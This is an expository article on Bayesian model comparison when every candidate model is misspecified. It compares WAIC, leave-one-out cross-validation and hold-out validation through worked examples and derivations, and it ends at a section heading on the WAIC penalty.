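# WAIC, leave-one-out cross-validation and hold-out validation as estimates of predictive loss when every model is wrong

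## What is being estimated, and the three ways to estimate it

Bayesian statisticians often compare models by predictive loss, which measures how badly each model predicts observations that were not used to fit it. New observations are seldom available when models are compared, so the loss has to be estimated from the data already collected. Three estimators are in common use. Hold-out validation fits the model to one part of the data and scores it on the rest. Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) predicts each observation from all the others. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which Sumio Watanabe introduced, fits the model once to all the data, scores it on the same data and adds a penalty, because a model scored on its own training data looks better than it is.

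People who need these estimators typically have several models and believe none of them. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, develops the theory for users who write down a model and a prior while knowing that both are fictional. The data come from an unknown process q, and the candidate models are scored against q. Watanabe uses de Finetti's theorem to defend assuming q, even for someone who believes none of the models. A model that treats the order of the observations as irrelevant already implies that they are independent draws from some unknown distribution, so anyone who rejects q must reject the candidate models too. Watanabe accepts that this argument justifies q only within the modeller's own mathematics. The scores have an objective scientific meaning only when there are outside reasons to think that such a process exists.

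### The loss and its parts

A probabilistic forecast gives a density (for counts, a probability) to every possible outcome. Its log loss on the outcome y that occurs is −log p(y), where log is the natural logarithm. A confident forecast that misses has a very high loss. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) note in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* that, up to rescaling, the logarithmic score is the only one that is both proper (a forecaster does best by reporting honest beliefs) and local (only the density at the outcome that occurs counts). For continuous data the loss can be negative, since a density can exceed one.

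Four waiting times in minutes, in the order recorded, will do as a data set: 1, 3, 2, 6. Take a model in which each time is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and put a flat prior on θ. The posterior distribution, which is the prior times the likelihood of the data, rescaled to integrate to one, is then normal around the sample mean of 3 with variance 1/4. The posterior predictive distribution averages the model's forecast for a new observation ỹ over that posterior:

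p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

Here it is normal with mean 3 and variance 1 + 1/4 = 1.25.

Now suppose that the times really come from an exponential distribution with mean 2 and hence variance 4, a fact available to someone running a simulation and to nobody else. The generalisation loss G is the expected log loss of the fitted model on a new observation from the true process:

G = −∫ q(ỹ) log p(ỹ | y) dỹ

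For a normal forecast, the integral depends on q only through its mean and variance, and equals ½ log(2π) + ½ log 1.25 + (4 + (3 − 2)²)/(2 × 1.25) = 0.919 + 0.112 + 2.000 = 3.031. In regression, where each outcome comes with input values, defining G also requires deciding whether the new observation arrives at one of the old inputs or at a new one.

A single parameter value has a loss too, L(θ) = −∫ q(ỹ) log p(ỹ | θ) dỹ. In the example it is lowest at θ = 2, where it equals 2.919, the best attainable loss, L0. A forecaster who knew q exactly would have a loss equal to the entropy of the exponential distribution, 1 + log 2 = 1.693. The gap of 1.226 between this and L0 arises because the model is wrong, and more data does not reduce it. The excess loss, G − L0 = 0.112, arises because θ has to be learned from four observations, and on average it shrinks roughly like 1/(2n). Inaccurate computation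 can add a further error to any estimate of G, but not here, because this model has closed formulas.

A model is misspecified, or in Watanabe's term unrealizable, when no value of its parameters reproduces q. L0 differs from one misspecified model to the next. A normal model with variance 4 instead of 1 has an L0 of 2.112, though it is still wrong about waiting times, which are never negative and skew to the right. Excess loss is positive on average in this example, but it can be negative for a particular sample. If the sample mean had been exactly 2, G for the variance-1 model would have been 2.631, which is below that model's L0. This can happen because averaging over θ gives a wider forecast than any single θ does, and the true process is wider still.

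A model, right or wrong, is regular for q when exactly one parameter value attains L0 and the Hessian of L (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, so that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate. A model that is not regular is singular. Both waiting-time models are regular. Such a model becomes singular if its mean is written as a product of two parameters, θ = ab, because every pair with ab = 2 is then equally good. Mixtures and neural networks are the singular models that matter in practice.

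### Four formulas and a hand calculation

Write p(yᵢ | y) for the posterior predictive density at an observation that was itself in the fit, and p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) for the density at the same observation after a refit without it. With every quantity as an average per observation, Watanabe's definitions are:

- Training loss: T = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y)
- WAIC: W = T + (1/n) Σ Var[log p(yᵢ | θ)], where the variance is over the posterior distribution of θ
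- Exact LOO: C = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)
- Hold-out: H = −(1/n₂) Σ log p(yⱼ | training part), where the sum runs over the n₂ observations outside a training part of size n₁

None of the four uses any information about q.

For the variance-1 model, the residuals from the mean of 3 are −2, 0, −1 and 3, and their squares average 3.5. The training loss is therefore 0.919 + 0.112 + 3.5/(2 × 1.25) = 2.431, which is 0.6 below G and even below L0.

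Gelman and colleagues give a closed form for this model's WAIC penalty. An observation with residual r contributes r²/n + 1/(2n²), which is 1.031, 0.031, 0.281 and 2.281 for the four waiting times. These sum to 3.625, and adding a quarter of that, 0.906, to the training loss gives W = 3.337.

Exact LOO needs four refits, each leaving out one observation. Without the 6, the other three times average 2, so the forecast is normal with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1/3. The 6 is 4 minutes above that mean, and its loss is 7.063. Leaving an observation out of the fit multiplies its residual by 4/3, and the average loss over the four observations is C = 0.919 + 0.144 + 2.333 = 3.396.

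Hold-out validation fits the model to the first two times, 1 and 3, and scores the forecast on 2 and 6. The forecast has mean 2 and variance 1.5, so the squared errors are 0 and 16, and H = 3.788.

The table adds the same calculations for the variance-4 model, and the averages over repeated samples of four from the exponential distribution.

| | Variance 1, these data | Variance 1, average | Variance 4, these data | Variance 4, average |
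|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss T | 2.431 | 2.231 | 2.074 | 2.024 |
| WAIC | 3.337 | 3.012 | 2.324 | 2.242 |
| Exact LOO | 3.396 | 3.063 | 2.339 | 2.256 |
| Hold-out, two and two | 3.788 | 3.122 | 2.481 | 2.315 |
| Generalisation loss G of the fit to all four | 3.031 | 3.031 | 2.224 | 2.224 |

G is the same in both columns for each model because the sample mean is exactly one standard error from the true mean, which makes this fit typical. WAIC and LOO are both too high on these data because the four times are a little more spread out than samples of four usually are.

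### Three scales for the same number

Papers report these quantities on different scales, sometimes under the same name. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2016) uses a sum instead of an average and drops the minus sign. Its elpd, the expected log pointwise predictive density for a new data set, is −n times G. The LOO estimate of elpd is −nC, the WAIC estimate is −nW, and higher is better. Gelman and colleagues multiply that sum by −2, which gives 2nW, so lower is better. On these three scales, exact LOO for the four waiting times is 3.396, −13.58 or 27.17, and WAIC is 3.337, −13.35 or 26.69. A hold-out sum covers only n₂ observations, so it has to be divided by n₂ before any comparison.

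*Cross-validation FAQ* (Vehtari, 2020) traces the factor of −2 to maximum likelihood, where for a normal model with known variance −2 times the log score equals squared error, up to a constant. Watanabe's definition of WAIC doesn't include the factor, but later authors kept it to put WAIC on the same scale as DIC, an older criterion. The scale matters when applying rules of thumb. Vehtari regards an elpd difference below 4 as small, which corresponds to 8 on the scale with the factor of −2 and, with 100 observations, to 0.04 per observation.

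### What each estimator is unbiased for

Each term of exact LOO scores a fit to n − 1 observations on one further observation from the same process. When the observations are independent, the left-out one is as good as new, so the term's expected value is the expected generalisation loss after n − 1 observations. The n terms depend on one another, since their training sets overlap almost entirely, but dependence does not affect the mean of a sum. Hence, as Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, puts it,

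E[Cₙ] = E[Gₙ₋₁]

The argument does not require the model to be right or regular, or n to be large. In the table, 3.063 is exactly the average loss of the variance-1 model after three observations.

Given the training part, the remaining observations are fresh draws, so the hold-out estimate H is unbiased for the generalisation loss of the model fitted to those n₁ observations. Averaged over training parts as well, H is unbiased for the expected loss at sample size n₁, again for any model. The figure 3.122 is the average loss after two observations.

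Both estimators are therefore slightly pessimistic about a fit to all n, because a fit to fewer observations usually predicts worse. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point for cross-validation with larger folds. For LOO the pessimism is tiny. In the waiting-time models it equals ½ log(n²/(n² − 1)), which is 0.032 with four observations and 0.00005 with a hundred. It can be hard to see even with folds of ten. In a simulated linear regression with 90 observations and 10 covariates, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports an average cross-validated absolute error of 0.859 from fits to 80 observations, against 0.851 for fits to all 90. That gap is negligible compared with how much the estimate varies between data sets. Corrections for the bias exist, but Vehtari thinks they tend to add so much variance that nothing is gained. The bias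 is larger when half the data are held out, and on the waiting times the hold-out estimate is 0.091 too high on average.

WAIC estimates the predictive loss of the model fitted to all n observations. As n grows, the difference between E[Gₙ] and E[Wₙ] vanishes faster than 1/n. The proof assumes independent observations and some technical conditions, including a bounded parameter set. For parameter values near the best ones, the log ratio of the best density in the model to the density at that value must also have a mean under q that is at least a fixed multiple of its mean square. Watanabe notes that this condition holds whenever the model is regular or correctly specified. When the model is both singular and misspecified, the condition holds in some cases and fails in others.

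At small n, WAIC can have a smaller bias than LOO on a moderately wrong model and a much larger one on a badly wrong model. For the variance-1 model and a true variance of v, WAIC's bias (the average of W minus the average of G) is 1/(2n²) − v/(n²(n + 1)). With n = 4, this is −0.019 when v = 4 and −0.281 when v = 25, while LOO's bias is 0.032 in both cases.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

An estimator with small bias is nearly right on average over repeated data sets. This is the property that theorems most often establish, but the estimator can still be far off on the data set in hand.

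An estimate has small variance if it would change little with another sample or another split. In hold-out validation, the four waiting times can be divided into two for fitting and two for testing in six ways, and for the variance-1 model these splits give values of H from 1.538 to 4.872. The variance is also hard to estimate. In LOO every observation belongs to n − 1 training sets, so the terms are not independent, and *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) cites a proof that no generally unbiased estimator of the variance exists. The *loo glossary* in the documentation of Stan, a widely used Bayesian software package, states that with few observations or severe misspecification the true standard error can be twice the reported one.

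A stricter requirement is that the estimate be close to the loss of the particular fit the analyst will use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for linear regression by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of fits to other data sets from the same population, not the loss of this fit. They find the same for data splitting and several other popular methods. Hold-out does measure the loss of the model fitted to the training portion of the data, but analysts usually refit to all the data afterwards.

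In the Bayesian setting, the excess loss is G minus L0, and LOO's estimate of it is LOO minus the loss of the best parameter value on the same data. Watanabe (2022) finds that the two sum to a constant to leading order, so when one is high the other is low. WAIC has the same defect. Watanabe gives no intuitive explanation for the general case, but the algebra is short for a normal mean. A sample mean far from the true mean of 2 raises G. It also lowers the squared residuals relative to those around the true mean, because a sample always lies closest to its own average, and this lowers LOO's estimate. In 200 simulated data sets from a matrix factorisation model, the excess loss averaged 0.071 and LOO's estimate averaged 0.069, but the root mean square difference between the two was 0.037, about half the average excess loss.

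Ranking models correctly is a different requirement, and in some ways an easier one, because models scored on the same data share much of their sampling error and some of their bias. For the waiting times, WAIC, LOO and hold-out all estimate a lower loss for the variance-4 model, by 1.01, 1.06 and 1.31. The true difference is 0.81, so all three overestimate it but have the right sign. An unlucky split can still reverse the order. When the models are fit to 1 and 6 and tested on 2 and 3, hold-out estimates a loss of 1.54 for the variance-1 model and 1.92 for the variance-4 model, which is the better one. Ranking is hardest when models make very similar predictions, because the usual standard error of the difference is then most likely to be too small.

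Finally, a reliable estimator gives a warning when it fails. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry found in simulations that WAIC becomes unreliable if the posterior variance of any observation's log-likelihood exceeds 0.4. For the variance-1 model, two of the four waiting times exceed this threshold, at 1.03 and 2.28. WAIC still came within 0.06 of exact LOO, so exceeding the threshold indicates a risk of error but doesn't prove one. The variances also sum to 3.6, which is WAIC's effective number of parameters, although the model has only one parameter. According to the Stan glossary, when the LOO version of this count is above the actual number of parameters, the model may be severely misspecified. The fast approximation to LOO that avoids the refits has its own diagnostic, Pareto k.

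Even LOO by refitting can be inaccurate when its densities are computed from simulated posterior draws. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, give each method an estimate of its computational error and a rule for when to trust it, and they checked these in 100 runs on each of 37 combinations of model and data. Refitting, the usual gold standard, sometimes gave wrong answers, and its diagnostic flagged those cases. These diagnostics measure error relative to the exact LOO value, so a computation can pass all of them and still be far from the predictive loss of the particular fitted model.

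## A normal model with the wrong spread: why WAIC and leave-one-out agree even though the model is false

The variance-1 model of the waiting times had the wrong variance and only four observations from which to estimate the mean. Fifty observations nearly remove the second problem, so we can study the wrong variance on its own.

The model stays the same, with each observation normal with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and a flat prior on μ. The true process q may be any distribution with mean m and finite variance v, since the expected losses depend on q only through m and v. In the numerical example, n = 50 and v = 4, so the true standard deviation is twice the model's. The best attainable loss is L0 = ½ log(2π) + v/2 = 2.919, at μ = m. Estimating μ from 50 observations adds at most a few hundredths to this loss.

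### Expected losses in closed form

The plug-in forecast leaves out the uncertainty about μ and uses a normal distribution centred on the sample mean ȳ, with variance 1. The expected squared distance between ȳ and m is v/n, and squared error counts half in the loss, so the expected excess loss is v/(2n), or 0.040.

The Bayesian forecast has the same centre and the slightly larger variance 1 + 1/n. A new observation lies at an expected squared distance of v + v/n = v(1 + 1/n) from ȳ. The normal log loss divides that distance by twice the forecast variance, and the factor 1 + 1/n cancels:

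E[G] = ½ log(2π) + ½ log(1 + 1/n) + v/2 = L0 + ½ log(1 + 1/n)

The excess loss is 0.0099, about a quarter of the plug-in figure, and does not depend on v. Widening the forecast adds ½ log(1 + 1/n) to the loss and removes exactly the v/(2n) caused by the error in the forecast's centre.

This is a little surprising, because the posterior distribution itself has the wrong width. Its standard deviation is 1/√n = 0.14 whatever process produced the data, while ȳ varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.28. An interval for μ is therefore half as wide as it should be. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general feature of large samples, where the posterior has the same limiting form for right and wrong models but the sampling variance of the estimate depends on the true process. The model can thus give bad intervals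 for μ and still have an ordinary excess loss, with the damage to prediction appearing in L0.

The expected value of leave-one-out is the expected loss after n − 1 observations, so its excess is ½ log(1 + 1/(n − 1)) = −½ log(1 − 1/n), or 0.0101.

WAIC is the training loss plus a penalty. Let S² be the average squared residual around ȳ, which has expected value v(1 − 1/n). The training loss then has an expected excess of ½ log(1 + 1/n) − v/(n + 1), which is −0.0685. The penalty is S²/n + 1/(2n²), with expected value 0.0786, so WAIC's expected excess is 0.0101. For large n the penalty is approximately v/n. If it depended only on the number of parameters, it would be approximately 1/n, and WAIC's expected excess would be about −0.05.

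| Expected excess loss, n = 50 | v = 0.25 | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss T | 0.0050 | −0.0097 | −0.0685 | −0.4803 |
| WAIC penalty | 0.0051 | 0.0198 | 0.0786 | 0.4902 |
| WAIC | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0099 |
| Exact LOO | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| True value, Bayesian forecast | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The training loss is too optimistic by about v/n, which is 25/n when the variance is 25. The WAIC penalty, computed from the posterior variances of the log-likelihoods, grows with v by almost the same amount, so it nearly cancels this optimism.

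These are averages over many samples, and estimates from single samples vary widely around them. If the true process is normal with v = 4, the standard deviation of exact LOO across samples is about 0.40, forty times the excess loss. WAIC has the same error because it is nearly the same function of S². On any one data set the two differ by about 0.00003, so their agreement is not evidence that either is close to the true loss.

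### Criteria that count parameters

Akaike's information criterion (AIC) estimates the loss of the plug-in forecast made with the maximum likelihood estimate. On the per-observation scale in Watanabe's *WAIC and WBIC*, AIC is the training loss at that estimate plus d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations.

Here the estimate is ȳ, and its training loss is on average v/(2n) = 0.040 below the best loss that any value of μ can attain. The true loss of the plug-in forecast is on average 0.040 above that best loss, so the training loss is too low by v/n = 0.080. AIC adds only 1/n = 0.020, which leaves it 0.060 too low on average and still 0.020 below the best attainable loss. As Li and colleagues note, AIC's derivation assumes that every candidate model contains the true process or approximates it well.

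Kei Takeuchi removed that requirement in 1976. His criterion (TIC) replaces the count d with the trace of a product of two matrices. Let θ0 be the parameter value that attains L0. Then

I = ∫ ∇log p(y | θ0) ∇log p(y | θ0)ᵀ q(y) dy

J = −∫ ∇² log p(y | θ0) q(y) dy

I measures how much the gradient of the log density varies between observations, and J measures how sharply the expected loss curves at its minimum. When a regular model is correct, I equals J, so IJ⁻¹ is the identity matrix and its trace is d. For the normal model with variance 1, the gradient at y is y − m, so I = v, J = 1 and the trace is v. Takeuchi's penalty is v/n = 0.080, which brings the expected excess to exactly its target of 0.040.

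In practice the analyst must estimate the trace from the same data. The natural estimate here is S², which gives an average TIC of 0.0384. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) cites a formula from a 1977 paper by Mervyn Stone that implies cross-validated log loss and the trace-penalised criterion agree for large n. In the example, leave-one-out applied to the plug-in forecast has an expected excess of v/(2(n − 1)), or 0.041.

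There is still a case for AIC. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) warns that the usual estimate of the trace has a large variance, while a parameter count has none. It adds that a badly wrong model also has a worse log-likelihood, and that this difference grows in proportion to n while the penalty stays constant. The normal example supports this. The true difference in plug-in loss between the variance-1 model and the one with the correct variance of 4 is 0.837, and AIC estimates 0.777 on average. The error is the same 0.060 as before, too small to reverse the order.

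The deviance information criterion (DIC), which David Spiegelhalter and colleagues proposed in 2002, adds a penalty to the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters. The penalty is 2/n times the average amount, over the posterior, by which the summed loss exceeds its value at that mean. In this model that average is exactly ½ whatever the data, so DIC equals AIC and averages −0.020. For a Bayesian target, Watanabe's paper on asymptotic equivalence examines a version that adds the same penalty to the Bayesian training loss T. Its expected excess is (3d/2 − tr(IJ⁻¹))/n to leading order, or −0.05 in the example, compared with a true Bayesian excess of 0.01.

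| Expected excess loss, n = 50 | v = 0.25 | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, and DIC at the posterior mean | 0.0175 | 0.0100 | −0.0200 | −0.2300 |
| TIC with estimated trace | 0.0024 | 0.0096 | 0.0384 | 0.2400 |
| True value, plug-in forecast | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| DIC from the training loss T | 0.0250 | 0.0103 | −0.0485 | −0.4603 |
| True value, Bayesian forecast | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

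All the criteria are close to their targets at v = 1. When the model's variance is too large, as in the first column, AIC and both forms of DIC are too high.

DIC and WAIC both compute their penalties from the posterior, but the result can depend on whether the log-likelihoods are summed before or after taking the variance. *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC* (2026) builds a DIC whose penalty comes from the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, and shows that this penalty and WAIC's have the same limit under standard regularity conditions. The two penalties differ when the model's variance is wrong. The gradients of the fifty log-likelihoods sum to zero at ȳ, so the total hardly changes as μ varies over the posterior, and the DIC penalty is 1. WAIC takes the variance of each log-likelihood before adding, so the individual gradients do not cancel and its penalty is close to 4. Li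 and colleagues describe a variant of DIC for misspecified models that corrects the penalty by multiplying the posterior covariance by the average squared gradient. In the normal example this gives S², the same as Takeuchi's estimate.

### The trace in general

For any regular misspecified model with d parameters, Watanabe (2009), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, proves the pattern of the first table. Let V be the sum of the posterior variances of the log-likelihoods, which is n times the WAIC penalty. Up to terms smaller than 1/n,

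E[G] = L0 + d/(2n)

E[T] = L0 + d/(2n) − tr(IJ⁻¹)/n

and E[V] tends to tr(IJ⁻¹). WAIC, which is T + V/n, therefore has the same expected value as G. It obtains Takeuchi's trace from posterior draws, without any derivatives. Watanabe also shows that V and the empirical trace differ by an amount of order 1/n on the same data, although each strays from the true trace by an amount of order 1/√n. In the example the two are S² + 1/(2n) and S². They are 0.01 apart, and S² itself has a standard deviation of about 0.8 if the data are normal.

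The excess of the plug-in forecast is tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), so averaging over the posterior lowers the expected loss when the trace exceeds d and raises it when the trace is smaller. Watanabe's general discussion reverses this inequality, but the worked example that follows, on this same normal model, is correct. A remark in Watanabe's paper on unknown information sources also wrongly gives the Bayesian excess as tr(IJ⁻¹)/(2n), whereas the paper's own formulas require d/(2n).

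In practice, the trace can be far from the parameter count. Frison (2023), in *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD*, fitted a decaying exponential to a signal from 1,009 simulated configurations of the strong nuclear force. The model has two parameters, an amplitude and the energy of a particle called the pion. It treats the time points of the signal as independent, although they are strongly correlated. WAIC's effective number of parameters was 16.8 instead of 2. Halving the model's assumed noise variance raised the number to 32.6 and doubling it lowered the number to 8.3, almost in inverse proportion, as the trace formula predicts. Across these fits, the formula agreed with the computed penalty to within a few percent.

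He also tuned the noise until the penalty was about 2, the number of parameters. This model's WAIC, summed over the data, was worse by about 10,000 because the tuned noise variance was eight times as large as before. A penalty that matches the parameter count therefore doesn't show that a model is good. The estimated energy was practically the same in all four fits, but its stated uncertainty varied by a factor of almost four.

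### Why the two estimates match

The agreement between LOO and WAIC is more general than the normal example, and Watanabe's paper on asymptotic equivalence explains it with a single function. For a number α, average the α-th power of each observation's density over the posterior, take logarithms, and average over the observations:

F(α) = (1/n) Σ log E_θ[p(yᵢ | θ)^α]

For each observation, this is the cumulant generating function of the log-likelihood under the posterior. Its first derivative at α = 0 is the posterior mean of the log-likelihood, its second is the posterior variance, and its higher derivatives are the higher cumulants. F(0) = 0, and F(1) = −T by the definition of the training loss.

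LOO is also a value of F. Removing yᵢ from the data divides the posterior density at each θ by p(yᵢ | θ), up to a constant. The forecast density for yᵢ is then the average of p(yᵢ | θ) × 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which is 1, divided by the average of 1/p(yᵢ | θ), both taken over the full posterior. Its negative logarithm is log E_θ[1/p(yᵢ | θ)], and averaging over the observations gives

C = F(−1) − F(0) = F(−1)

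WAIC adds the average posterior variance to the training loss, so

W = −F(1) + F″(0)

A Taylor expansion of each around α = 0, with all derivatives taken at 0, gives

C = −F′ + ½F″ − ⅙F‴ + (1/24)F⁗ − …

W = −F′ + ½F″ − ⅙F‴ − (1/24)F⁗ − …

The expansions of WAIC and the leave-one-out loss match through third order. The odd terms of −F(1) and F(−1) are equal, and WAIC's penalty of one posterior variance, F″, changes the second-order term of −F(1) from −½F″ to +½F″, as in F(−1). The two losses first differ at fourth order, by F⁗/12.

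The size of the gap between C and W depends on how tightly the posterior concentrates. Adding a constant in θ to an observation's log-likelihood changes only the first cumulant. So, from the second order on, Watanabe can replace log p(y | θ) with f(y, θ) = log p₀(y) − log p(y | θ), where p₀ is the best density in the model. Under the posterior, f is of order 1/√n, so the k-th derivative is of order n^(−k/2). The fourth derivative, and hence the gap, is of order n⁻². This holds for C and W computed from one data set as well as for their averages, but only with the ordinary posterior. If the analyst raises the likelihood to a power other than 1, as some methods do, the third-order terms no longer match and the gap is of order n^(−3/2).

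The normal model allows a check, because F has a closed form:

F(α) = −(α/2) log(2π) − ½ log(1 + α/n) − αS² / (2(1 + α/n))

Its fourth derivative at 0 is 12S²/n³ + 3/n⁴, so the gap is roughly S²/n³, which is smaller than the general bound by a factor of n. This gives the 0.00003 found above for fifty observations. For the four waiting times it gives 0.055, and the actual gap is 0.059.

This argument doesn't require any parameter value to reproduce q. The identity for LOO follows from Bayes' rule, the Taylor expansion is calculus, and the comparison density p₀ is the best one in the model, whether or not the model contains q. The true process affects the size of f, and it must produce independent observations for the step from LOO to the true loss. E[C] is the expected loss after n − 1 observations, and one more observation changes that loss by an amount of order n⁻², so LOO and WAIC both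 have a bias of order n⁻².

Watanabe's higher-order formulas for regular models give this bias as d/(2n²) for both estimators. In the example it is 1/(2n²) = 0.0002, the difference between 0.0101 and 0.0099. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, state that the bias vanishes faster than n⁻², but the normal model is a counterexample.

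### The assumptions

Watanabe takes independent draws from q as given, and supposes that some parameter value attains L0 and that all the values that attain it give the same density p₀. Four further assumptions carry the bound on f:

1. The parameter set is compact (closed and bounded), has an interior, and has a boundary that analytic functions describe.
2. The prior is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a strictly positive smooth one.
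3. f(y, θ) is an analytic function of θ, and its s-th absolute moment under q is finite for some s of at least 8.
4. For parameter values close to optimal, the mean of f under q is at least a fixed positive multiple c of the mean of f².

Hayashi and colleagues restate the same list with s of at least 6, and remark explicitly that it does not include realisability.

A wrong model could do harm through the fourth assumption, and the normal example shows how that assumption works. Let δ = μ − m. Then f has mean δ²/2 and mean square vδ² + δ⁴/4, so near the optimum the ratio of the mean to the mean square is approximately 1/(2v). This ratio is ½ when the model's variance is correct and ⅛ when v = 4. In any regular model, the mean of f is approximately ½δᵀJδ and the mean square is approximately δᵀIδ. Both are quadratic in δ, and J is positive definite, so a suitable c exists however wrong the model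 is.

The example breaks the first assumption because the flat prior covers the whole real line. It may also break the third. If the true process is, for example, Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, v is finite but the eighth moment is not. The closed formulas for the averages still hold, so the assumptions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary.

Two constants summarise each case. The learning coefficient λ is the constant in the average excess loss λ/n. The singular fluctuation ν is half the limit of the expected value of V.

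| | Regular | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | Covered; λ = ν = d/2 | Covered; mathematicians have found λ for several models |
| Unrealisable | Covered; λ = d/2, ν = ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) | Covered only where assumption 4 holds; λ and ν generally unknown |

Watanabe established WAIC first for realisable singular models, then for unrealisable regular models, and then for unrealisable singular models that satisfy a further condition. Where that condition fails, the losses may follow different asymptotic laws. For unrealisable regular models, the asymptotic-equivalence paper gives ν as the whole trace, but its own definition of ν implies half the trace, as do the 2009 paper and the later paper on unknown information sources.

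The theorems do not specify how large n has to be, but the normal model gives a rough idea. The expected gap between LOO and WAIC is about v/n³ and the excess loss is about 1/(2n), so the gap matters only when v is comparable to n²/2. With fifty observations, the gap equals the excess loss when v is about 1,260, which makes the real standard deviation about 35 times the model's, but with four observations this happens when v is only about 9.

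## A regression with one high-leverage point: where WAIC and leave-one-out separate

In the normal model of the last case, every observation had the same weight, 1/n, in the fitted mean, and with fifty observations LOO and WAIC were nearly equal. In a regression, an observation's weight depends on the inputs. One observation at an unusual input can affect the fitted line as much as all the others together, and LOO and WAIC can then differ a great deal. Which of them is closer to the true predictive loss depends largely on the inputs at which the analyst wants to predict.

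Suppose someone hangs weights on a spring and measures how far it stretches. Sixteen readings use a load of 1 kg and one uses 4 kg. In the model, the stretch is θ times the load plus normal noise with an assumed variance s² of 1 mm², and θ has a flat prior. The light readings average 10 mm, with a mean squared deviation of 1 mm² around that average, and the heavy reading is 46 mm. Least squares gives θ = (16 × 10 + 4 × 46)/32 = 10.75 mm per kg, where 32 is the sum of the squared loads. The fitted stretch at 4 kg is 43 mm, so the heavy reading has a residual of 3 mm, three times the assumed standard deviation. A fit to the light readings alone has a slope of 10 mm per kg and misses the heavy reading by 6 mm.

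The leverage h of an observation is the rate at which its fitted value changes with its own outcome. Increasing the heavy reading by 1 mm would increase the fitted stretch at 4 kg by 0.5 mm, so its leverage is 0.5. In this model h is the squared load divided by the sum of squared loads, which gives 1/32 for each light reading. For any linear regression with input matrix X, the leverages are the diagonal elements of the hat matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which turns observed outcomes into fitted ones. They depend only on the inputs, lie between 0 and 1, and add up to the number of coefficients.

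### The two losses for one observation

Under the posterior, the height of the line at an observation's input is normal around the fitted value, with variance s²h. The forecast for a new outcome at that input then has variance s²(1 + h), which gives the training loss. The log-likelihood of the observation is, up to a constant, −(r − δ)²/(2s²), where r is the residual and δ is the height of the line minus the fitted value. The posterior variance of this log-likelihood, r²h/s² + h²/2, is the observation's share of the WAIC penalty.

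Exact LOO doesn't require any refitting here. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, recall the standard shortcut for least squares, by which leaving an observation out of the fit changes its residual from r to r/(1 − h). The forecast variance becomes s²/(1 − h). For the spring this gives a residual of 6 mm and a variance of 2 mm², as a refit does. Leaving out the constant ½ log(2πs²), which all the losses share, the terms are:

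- LOO: −½ log(1 − h) + r²/(2s²(1 − h))
- WAIC: ½ log(1 + h) + r²/(2s²(1 + h)) + r²h/s² + h²/2
- LOO minus WAIC: −½ log(1 − h²) − h²/2 + (r²/s²) × h³/(1 − h²)

With the constant restored, the heavy reading has a loss of 10.27 under LOO and 8.75 under WAIC, a gap of 1.52. The sixteen light readings together add 0.0008 to the gap. Averaged over all seventeen observations, LOO is 2.243 and WAIC is 2.153. The difference of 0.089 is about three times 1/(2n), the average increase in expected predictive loss from estimating one parameter.

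| LOO minus WAIC for one observation | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 | h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of one assumed standard deviation | 0.001 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| Residual of three assumed standard deviations | 0.009 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Average when the model is right | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The values in the bottom row are much smaller than those in the middle row because high-leverage points tend to have small residuals. The fitted line moves towards the point, so when the model is right the residual has a standard deviation of only s√(1 − h). At h = 0.8, a residual of 3s is 6.7 standard deviations, which a correct model would practically never produce. A very large gap therefore requires both an isolated input and a model that fits badly there.

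Neither part of the gap can be negative, so in this model WAIC is never above LOO. As h approaches 1, the LOO term grows without limit while the WAIC term stays finite. At h = 1 the other observations contain no information about the line at that input, so with a flat prior no proper forecast exists.

Watanabe (2015), in *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design in Regular Asymptotic Theory*, proves that the gap between the two estimates is of order n⁻³ in regular models, a factor of n smaller than the general bound, because the posterior is nearly normal and the leading parts of the fourth cumulant cancel. The regression formula agrees if every leverage shrinks like 1/n, since the gap contains h³. The paper includes an experiment of this kind, a regression on five normally distributed inputs, in which Watanabe used each criterion to choose the precision of the prior.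 The average choice was 5.006 with LOO and 5.002 with WAIC. In the spring experiment, 1,600 light readings instead of sixteen would reduce the leverage of the heavy one to 0.01. But when the inputs come from a distribution with infinite variance, new extreme values keep arriving and the largest leverage need not shrink.

### The WAIC penalty as a sum of influences

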